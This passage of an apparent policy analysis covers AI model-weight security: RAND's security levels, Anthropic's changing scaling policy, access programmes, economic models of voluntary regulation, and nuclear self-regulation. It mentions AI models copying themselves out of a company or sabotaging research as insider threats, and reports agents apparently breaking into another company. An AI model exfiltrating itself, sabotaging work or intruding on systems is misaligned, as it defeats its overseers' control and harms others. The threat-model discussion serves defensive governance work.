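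Many of these defences are designed to stop outsiders. An employee with legitimate access can get past most of them, so developers log who touches the weights and look for unusual behaviour. Anthropic's plans included planting fake weights as traps. Nobody has a good reason to open them, so any alarm they trigger is unlikely to be false. Developers also have to watch their own AI models, which increasingly do research inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research as a new kind of insider.

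Finally, a developer depends on equipment and software made by others. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Anthropic planned to scan incoming software packages, keep an inventory of them and require a record of where each came from. Developers also need to check training data, because an attacker can plant text that corrupts the model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet detect this reliably when the attacker is skilled.

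Model weights are probably hardest to defend on the machines that answer paying customers, because a developer can't disconnect those from the internet as it can its training cluster. RAND did not believe in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### RAND's five security levels

A 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues grades a developer's security in levels, according to the kind of attacker it could probably withstand. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

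| Level | Attacker | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme |
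| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, occasional tests of staff integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and lists the defences it estimates are the minimum needed to do so. A developer could adopt everything listed for SL3 and still lose its weights to criminals through one badly configured system. RAND therefore warns against treating the lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. To guard against single failures, it also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

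The same state may be the attacker at both SL4, which covers standard operations, and SL5, which covers top-priority ones. Leading states can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. The level a developer needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants its model, and security that was once adequate can become inadequate as the model becomes more valuable.

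RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. They were most divided over measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Neither had run an audit, and both wanted companies to spend more on security, but they knew the field well and reached similar conclusions. If they were right, the typical developer in 2025 could stop ordinary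 professional hackers but not a foreign intelligence service.

A developer that protects its weights perfectly could still have the ideas behind them stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Someone can pass on an insight in a short conversation, so capping outgoing data does little to protect it.

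### Preparing for the most capable states

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, although they do not necessarily endorse everything it publishes. Its first draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

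The draft would place the weights in enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence failed. Staff would carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted disks. A wider research network with no internet connection would surround the enclaves. The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment.

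Companies that train a model across several sites exchange large amounts of data between the sites, which may be infeasible under these measures if the data has to travel on disks. Selling access would also be difficult. The draft covers development, training and a company's own use of its models, and Thiergart asked in her 2025 talk whether a developer could run a model at SL5 for outside users. Her group answers that the main user of SL5 would be a company close to automating AI research, which would by then earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

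Companies might not pay for all this voluntarily. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought existing incentives could get companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, but does not ask them to commit to it.

A private company may also be unable to reach SL5 without the state's help. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they are unsure whether it is enough. An employer cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. But in her talk, Thiergart argued that the American clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that many of their key technical staff are not citizens. The task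 force suggests classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law as possible solutions. A developer that wants SL5 may have to ask the state to vet its staff, which is one of the more intrusive state controls.

### What Anthropic promises in writing

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework to link stronger protection to more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, each with a dated list of changes, which makes it useful for studying how a company writes a voluntary promise and how long that promise lasts.

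Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out four thresholds. For each, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model greatly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better | Show that misuse or theft by individuals and small teams will not make a catastrophe much more likely |
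| A model can replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| AI systems trusted with sensitive work could sabotage it | Report on the systems' abilities and on how staff monitor them | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that leads to a catastrophe |
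| A model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, and log all critical development work | Show the same for attackers backed by top states, probably with security near SL4, and restrain even the chief executive |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's package of security measures and safeguards against misuse. It is different from RAND's SL3.

Anthropic recommends security near SL4 for the second and fourth thresholds but does not promise to reach it. The company says it cannot commit on its own to following the industry advice. A government could not tell from the company's policy whether Anthropic's weights would be safe from foreign intelligence services.

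None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, although Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability. The company's best-known act of restraint was therefore a decision its managers made outside those thresholds. This is an encouraging sign about the managers, but it suggests that the written policy is a poor guide to what the company will do.

Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it must submit one to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial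 interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything and publish their criticisms. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice. Nobody outside the company can veto changes.

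### How the promises changed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The extension was sensible if the old deadline was badly chosen, but it also shows how easily a company can change its own rule after breaking it.

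In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by ASL-3, its security standard for protecting model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard.

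Anthropic said it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that a jailbreak that works for everyone was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable for a spy who gives the weights to one government, since that government would be unlikely to share them with amateurs. It is weaker for an insider who posts them online, because anyone could then run the model without safeguards. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that a developer at SL3 should stop.

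The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced this pledge with public goals, regular reports and narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's reason was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every rival that will soon have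 one has its own risks under control. Both conditions require knowledge of competitors' secret work, so they may seldom be met.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the pledge. But he argues that people had relied on the pledge and that dropping it makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action and says it depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

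GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The research institute thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it will not follow. It values the new reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic's reason is coherent, but any developer with a serious competitor could give it. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would let a rival get ahead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to be in that position. A government that decided in September 2023 to rely on the pledge would have had to reconsider 29 months later.

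The goals that replaced the pledge are easier to change. Anthropic says that they are not hard commitments and that it will grade its progress in public. In April 2026, after launching the security research projects that one goal called for, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also reports that the company met its goal of building, by January 2027, a method of attacking its own safeguards that found at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for jailbreaks. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing the two on its safeguards against biological weapons. This is real progress on a measurable target, although Anthropic set the target and assessed the result itself, using its own comparison.

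### Restricting who may use a model

An access programme lets a developer offer vetted customers a model that it considers too dangerous for the public, while keeping the weights on its own systems. In 2024, Anthropic said it would assess whether an organisation was trustworthy and its purpose beneficial before letting it use a model with some safeguards relaxed. A laboratory testing vaccines or a bank testing its own defences may need answers that the public version blocks. For everyone else, Anthropic planned to use one set of classifiers to block dangerous exchanges as they happened and another to examine exchanges more thoroughly afterwards. A small model that needs little compute might scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one, with people reviewing the hardest cases.

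In the spring of 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that run critical infrastructure so that they could find and repair security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic committed $100 million to help them, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. That June, OpenAI also restricted its release of GPT-5.6, but less voluntarily, because the government had asked it to.

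Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. This was much less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could still shut the users out. But it shows a weakness in access programmes. A developer vets an organisation, but the organisation's employees and contractors are the ones who log in, and a password stolen from any of them may be enough to gain access. Adding partners makes the programme more useful for defence, but it also creates more accounts to protect.

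Just Security considers Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos reasonable but objects that the public had to depend on the company making it. No regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and the next developer might choose differently. The objection applies to every access programme, however well the developer runs it.

### Delays in 2026

Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to voluntary controls. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had halted internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not meet new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI's reason was that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "critical", the level of greatest concern in its own framework. The company restricted work on its own most valuable project while competitors were close behind. But the halt was partial, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to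 selected customers on 3 September, so the delay may have done the company little harm. The halt also came less than a month after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into another company, Hugging Face, and a company is likely to be most careful just after an accident.

On 30 November, Anthropic similarly decided to postpone its newest model by six weeks to develop stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, but in April it had made explicit in its policy that it was free to do so.

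This supports the view that a company's managers may be more careful than its written commitments require. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to give up a legal power, because managers with discretion to delay a release may also decide not to delay it. The pause was also limited to general release, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it would not prevent Anthropic from training further models or using them itself. Amodei called for federal pauses on training. This is consistent with the reasoning behind the February policy, under which Anthropic would not promise to stop development alone while its competitors continued.

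## When a voluntary programme can stand in for regulation

A company that is free to change its security rules may still protect its weights well if it would lose enough from a theft, or if it fears how the government would respond to carelessness. Economists have modelled both motives, mostly for ordinary computer security and pollution. These models cannot predict how much an AI developer will spend, but they help identify when a government could leave security to the companies.

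### What a firm will spend to protect itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, the firm knows what a breach would cost it, how likely an attack is, and how likely an attack is to succeed. Each extra dollar spent on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but by less than the previous dollar did. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss (the loss times its probability) by one dollar.

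An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose someone is certain to attack a developer, and the attack succeeds with probability

0.2 / (0.05z + 1)

where z is the developer's extra spending on security in millions of dollars. The risk is 20% if it spends nothing extra, 10% if it spends $20 million and 5% if it spends $60 million. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales and reputation, its total expected cost in millions is

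z + 2,000 × 0.2 / (0.05z + 1) = z + 400 / (0.05z + 1)

This cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

(0.05z + 1)² = 400 × 0.05 = 20

So 0.05z + 1 is about 4.47, the developer spends about $69 million, and the remaining risk of a breach is 0.2 / 4.47, or 4.5%.

Suppose instead that the theft would cost society $50 billion in total, including the developer's $2 billion. The same steps give (0.05z + 1)² = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The best level of spending for society is then about $427 million, which leaves a risk of 0.9%.

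A developer that stops spending on security at $69 million is acting in its own interest. The next dollar would save it slightly less than a dollar, but would save everyone combined about $25. Better information about the threat would not change its decision. It expects to lose $400 million with no extra security, so it would refuse to pay $427 million even for perfect protection. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned of such "rational underinvestment" by private firms.

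Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of formula, including the one used here, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents this ceiling as a practical benchmark for executives. In the example, the ceiling is about $147 million, roughly a third of what society needs the firm to spend. Following the benchmark protects shareholders, so it would be a mistake to use it to judge whether a developer protects the public.

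A government could not fully close the gap by making the developer pay for all the damage, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and victims cannot sue over a theft that nobody has detected.

### The threat of regulation

A firm may also spend more than its own losses justify in order to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that campaigning for regulation takes time and money, so consumers won't campaign if firms voluntarily clean up enough. They tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. The measure is imperfect because people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on firms as customers, employees and neighbours.

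Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting firm who both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. A voluntary agreement can be cheaper for both, because the firm chooses its own methods and the regulator has less to administer. In their model, the firm generally accepts a bigger clean-up when legislation is more likely.

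The invented developer shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a mandate would require the full $427 million of security and add $100 million in paperwork, delays and inspections. The developer would still face a 0.9% risk of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of about $18 million, so the mandate would cost it about $545 million in all. Without a mandate, its cheapest choice costs $159 million, made up of $69 million of spending and $89 million of expected loss.

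If the developer puts the chance of a mandate at 50%, refusing to volunteer has an expected cost halfway between these figures, or $352 million. Assume for now that volunteering removes the threat entirely. The developer will then accept any voluntary programme that costs it less than $352 million, so the most it will spend is the larger solution of

z + 400 / (0.05z + 1) = 352

which is about $329 million. If it puts the chance of a mandate at only 10%, refusing costs 0.1 × 545 + 0.9 × 159, or about $198 million, and the most it will spend is about $151 million.

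| Chance of a mandate if the developer refuses | Most it would spend voluntarily | Breach risk at that spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $69 million | 4.5% |
| 10% | $151 million | 2.3% |
| 50% | $329 million | 1.1% |
| 74% | $427 million | 0.9% |

If the mandate had a 74% chance of passing, the developer would volunteer everything it requires to avoid the $100 million burden. But the developer would rather spend less, and a government unsure of passing its mandate might accept less. If the chance were 50%, a government that cared about everyone's costs would do better to accept any offer above about $111 million than to pursue the mandate. The two sides would then bargain over a figure between $111 million and $329 million. This is why Segerson and Miceli conclude that a strong enough threat makes the ideal outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

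### When the threat fades

A developer that joined a programme because it expected regulation has less reason to keep it up once regulation becomes unlikely. In the example, when the chance of a mandate falls from 50% to 10%, the most the developer would spend falls by more than half and the risk of a breach doubles, even though the weights and the attackers are the same. The developer may be unable to sell an isolated building, but it can quickly cut security staff, loosen approval rules or postpone the next upgrade. A government that accepts a voluntary programme in place of a law therefore has to keep the option of passing one, or expect the programme to weaken.

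American AI developers had reason to think the threat of regulation had fallen in 2025, when the Trump administration rescinded Biden's reporting requirements and stopped enforcing the export control on weights, and that it had risen again after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. OpenAI's halt in August and Anthropic's delay in November both followed that letter. Fear of another letter may partly explain the two decisions, which would make them weaker evidence of what developers would do without such a threat.

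The threat of a mandate also has to depend on whether the developer volunteers. If the developer still faces a 25% chance of the mandate after volunteering, compared with 50% if it refuses, the most it would spend falls from $329 million to about $259 million. If the chance is 50% either way, the threat gives it no reason to volunteer. After what happened to Anthropic in June, other developers may have concluded that cooperating gives them little protection.

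A voluntary programme can itself weaken the threat of regulation. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so firms could use a weak programme with full membership to prevent a much stronger law. If the same is true of AI, a pledge that every leading developer signs could reduce the pressure for legislation before anyone has checked whether the signatories' model weights are more secure.

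Still, the law that a programme prevents may not have been a good one. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled a legislature that polluters lobby and an agreement that nobody can enforce in court. In the model, such an agreement never achieved the best outcome for society, but it could still do better than the legislation. The example above favours regulation because it assumes that the mandate would require exactly the right amount of security. If lobbying had reduced the requirement to $200 million, a government that accepted $250 million from a developer worried about legislation would have done better than by legislating.

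### Free riders and the weakest firm

Legislators usually threaten a whole industry with regulation, which gives each firm a reason to leave the voluntary effort to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms $4 per unit if they do not reach that target voluntarily.

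If both firms join a voluntary programme, each cuts two units and earns $96. But a firm that expects the other to join earns more by staying out, since it keeps its $100 while the other makes the whole cut and earns $84. The firm making the cut still prefers this to the tax, under which it would earn only $64. So one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the regulator gets the full reduction. The cut costs $16, twice as much as if the firms had shared it, because each further unit costs more to remove. With a tougher target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn $36, no more than under the tax, so the programme might fail altogether.

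Dawson and Segerson get a similar result for larger industries. Some firms join, others stay out, and those that join do enough to meet the target. That is fairly reassuring for pollution, because one factory's cuts can offset another's emissions. It is much less reassuring for model weights, because extra security at a careful company does not protect the weights of a careless one.

Suppose that four developers each face a 1% risk of a breach in a given year, a fifth faces 10%, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one suffers a breach is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%. If all five had a 1% risk, it would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Eliminating the risk at the four more careful developers would lower the total only to 10%, while halving the fifth developer's risk would lower it to about 8.7%.

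The risks are unlikely to be independent. All five developers may rely on the same chips or software, so one flaw could expose them all. A sensible attacker would also look for the weakest target first, which would raise the fifth developer's risk and somewhat lower the others'.

The careless firm may sincerely disagree about the danger. Mitch and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of catastrophic AI "preposterously ridiculous". A company whose managers agree with him will see little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe. They may also fear that careful rivals are asking for expensive standards to keep competitors out.

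An industry can sometimes deal with free riders itself. Companies can refuse to do business with a firm that ignores the common rules, or expel it from an association whose membership customers value. Mitch and colleagues found that electricity companies and payment-card firms set up joint standards because one careless member could harm the whole network. AI developers depend on each other much less, and a rival's breach may even win them customers. Their main shared interest is in avoiding a disaster at one company that could bring strict rules for all of them. A government can strengthen the pressure by threatening strict rules for the firms that stay out of the voluntary programme instead of for the whole industry, so that each firm gains from joining whatever the others do.

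### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the probabilities that these calculations require. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to work out how likely an attack is or how vulnerable the information is, and estimates of the harm from a stolen model are at least as uncertain. In the example, the ideal spending would be $180 million if the social loss were $10 billion instead of $50 billion, and $980 million if it were $250 billion. Two officials who disagreed about the harm could therefore want very different rules, and a developer could defend almost any budget by choosing its assumptions.

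Gordon and Loeb also say that they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, so the $50 billion figure is outside its intended range. The firm in their model is indifferent between a certain loss of $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the 1% chance, so for them the right spending on a potential catastrophe would be higher than the formula gives. The example therefore probably understates the gap between private and social spending.

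Protection also rises less smoothly with spending than the formula suggests. For example, half of an isolated data centre does not provide half the protection. In the second family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, protecting very vulnerable information costs so much that the firm should spend nothing on it. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, which will leak anyway because so many people know about it. Research ideas known to hundreds of engineers may be a similar case. Model weights may be more worth protecting, because a company can lock them up.

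Regulators make mistakes too. They may know less about a developer's systems than its engineers do, and may write rules for outdated technology. If officials forced the developer to replace its own measures with $427 million of required ones that were a tenth as effective per dollar, the risk of a breach would be 6.4%, compared with 4.5% under its own measures. Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules may favour large companies over small ones and slow American developers while foreign competitors carry on.

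The same knowledge that lets a firm avoid such mistakes can make a voluntary programme better than a mandate. Suppose the developer knows methods that are twice as effective per dollar as the ones officials would require, and puts the chance of a mandate at 50%. It would now spend up to $319 million voluntarily, and at that level its risk of a breach would be 0.6%. The mandate would cost more and leave a risk of 0.9%. Without the threat of a mandate, however, the developer would use its better methods mainly to save money, spending $53 million and accepting a risk of 3.2%.

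Finally, some managers care about harm to other people. If the developer's managers gave outsiders' losses a tenth of the weight they give their own, they would spend about $145 million without any threat of a mandate. An entirely selfish firm would spend only slightly more if it faced a 10% chance of one. Employees can have the same effect by refusing to work for a careless company. But a firm can also profit from its staff's good intentions. De Bettignies and Robinson describe a firm that lobbies for inefficient rules and then gains by behaving better than the rules require. In their model, corporate responsibility can raise or lower social welfare, depending on how costly it is to influence politicians. A developer that opposes legislation while exceeding the legal minimum could therefore be raising welfare or lowering it.

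### The case for self-regulation

The stronger argument for self-regulation does not assume that companies will always do the right thing. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should begin with persuasion and punish only if persuasion fails. They picture the available responses as a pyramid, with advice and negotiation at the base, where most cases end, followed by warnings, fines and criminal charges, and the loss of the firm's licence at the top.

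The order matters because firms differ. An inspector who treats a conscientious company as a suspect may teach it to do the legal minimum and hide its problems, while one who only ever persuades will be cheated by less conscientious companies. By starting gently and responding to what each firm does, the regulator can get willing cooperation from conscientious firms, still act against the others, and save its limited staff for the firms that need watching. Severe penalties for persistent offenders make early leniency possible, since firms know they will face those penalties if they abuse the regulator's patience.

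Ayres and Braithwaite also propose a middle course, enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules to suit its technology. The regulator approves them, the company's compliance staff check that people follow them, and the state can punish violations. Applied to AI, this would turn a developer's safety framework from a statement of intentions into a set of duties. The developer could still change its rules as the technology changed, but only with the regulator's agreement. To stop officials and companies from becoming too friendly, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups access to the same information as the regulator.

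Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), put more weight on what happens among companies. An industry can develop its own standards of responsible conduct, which managers come to see as part of doing their jobs well. Fellow professionals are often better than officials at telling real security from good paperwork, and a chief executive may find their criticism harder to ignore than a modest fine. Gunningham and Rees's cases include the institute that American nuclear operators founded to inspect one another and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In their view, self-regulation works only where a firm's interests closely match the public's or where outside pressure is strong enough to align them, and it usually works best with government and independent bodies behind it.

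Several of these arguments apply well to AI security. There are only a few frontier developers, so their security chiefs can know each other's work. Methods change too fast for a detailed rulebook, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Mitch and colleagues think developers might follow standards more faithfully if they had helped write them than if the government had imposed them. But they also expect an industry scheme to have weak incentives for joining, and to set lenient standards to avoid putting companies off.

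In June 2026, the American government had few steps to try between informal talks with Anthropic and a worldwide licence requirement. Such steps could include a formal warning, a deadline for repairs or a fine. A government in that position tends to overreact to a small problem or let it pass.

More steps would not help a regulator that cannot tell which firms deserve to move up them. An inspector can measure the pollution from a factory that breaks its promise to cut it, but a developer that neglects its security may look the same from outside as a careful one, sometimes even after a spy has copied its weights. To respond to a developer's actual conduct, the regulator would need people who can test the developer's defences, even if it lets the company choose them.

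## Nuclear power and nuclear materials

People often cite American nuclear power as an example of an industry that learned to regulate itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor owners founded a private institute to inspect their plants, and over the next three decades the plants ran far more safely and reliably. But the institute's inspections don't cover guards and fences. The government decides what kind of attack a plant must be able to defeat, and has tested the guards with mock attacks. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the government trusted companies to guard bomb-grade uranium, largely because the metal was expensive enough that they would want to protect it. It abandoned that approach after one company lost track of nearly 100 kilograms.

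### How reactor owners police one another

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments, and about half of a reactor's core melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough and urged the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every American company that operated commercial reactors had belonged to it continuously.

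About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant, some of them borrowed from other utilities. They watch the staff at work, test the operators on a simulator, and judge the plant against standards that the industry helped write and that are often stricter than the law. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a much reduced margin of safety) and gives the result privately to the company's chief executive. The company has to say how it will correct each weakness, and the next team checks whether it did.

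INPO's grades were confidential but hard for chief executives to ignore. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the institute, describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every utility's grades by name. An executive near the bottom of the list sat among peers who believed that his plant could ruin them. The book's title refers to this belief. After Three Mile Island, utilities expected another serious accident anywhere to turn the public and the government against all of them.

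INPO can also put pressure on a company directly. If a plant keeps performing poorly, INPO's head goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), Wallace, a former nuclear executive, recalls that some members resisted INPO for its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Wallace also says that INPO's pressure can lead a company to shut a plant or replace its leaders.

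A weakness of the system is that the inspected companies ultimately control INPO. Utility executives make up its board, and their companies' dues provide most of its budget. The companies have tolerated harsh inspections because each wants the others inspected harshly.

Insurance adds to the pressure. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement power. It reads INPO's reports, and Wallace says a plant's grade affects its premium and coverage. In 1991 the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the reports. The grades therefore affected what owners paid to insure against their own losses, which they already had good reason to avoid, rather than against harm to the public.

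The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a federal law, limits what reactor owners must pay for harm to the public. At first, each owner of a large reactor bought $60 million of insurance, the most that private insurers would sell, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress amended the law in 1975 so that if the damage exceeds one plant's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors contribute too. Each reactor's share is now about $158 million, payable over several years, and the pool totals roughly $16 billion. A company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

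Shared liability gives careful owners a reason to worry about careless ones, but it probably does not explain why owners founded INPO. In 1979 each reactor's share was only $5 million, far less than the cost of new rules or a long shutdown. The law also weakens an owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the owner's liability stops at the limit of the pool.

### Peach Bottom

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. It used this power on 31 March 1987 to shut down Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but by Rees's account the company's managers had done little about it.

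The company then had to satisfy the regulator before it could sell power from the plant again, and INPO's opinion became much harder to dismiss. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment that blamed its senior management. The company's chairman and its president soon announced that they were leaving. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, two years after closing it.

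INPO had seen the problem early and was willing to blame senior management, which is harder for a regulator checking a plant against written rules. But INPO's private criticism changed little until the government had closed the plant. Rees treats the NRC's power as essential to INPO's success, which is roughly what the economic models of voluntary programmes predict.

A company's performance could collapse even with both bodies watching. In the 1990s, all four of Connecticut's reactors went out of service. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), Senator Joseph Lieberman recalled that people had thought the reactors were among the best run in the industry before the NRC put them all on its list of problem plants. The NRC cleared the first of them to restart after one of its most extensive safety reviews ever.

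### What the regulator left to INPO

In 1990 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether the NRC was letting INPO do the agency's job. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC had inspectors stationed at every plant, and since August 1990 it had required them to read INPO's reports. The inspectors were not allowed to keep copies of the reports or base enforcement on them. NRC staff told GAO that they usually knew about serious problems before INPO reported them.

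In one clear case, INPO's evaluations replaced some NRC inspections. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine how ten plants were managed, up from three plants in 1979. Members of these teams also accompanied INPO on some of its early evaluations and found them similar to their own but more thorough. From 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections to between three and six a year but kept its other inspections, about 6,000 a year.

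This is a good example of the weak claim that private controls can let the state regulate less intensively. The regulator observed the private inspectors, judged them competent and stopped duplicating some of their work. It kept all its legal powers and almost all its inspections, so the saving was small.

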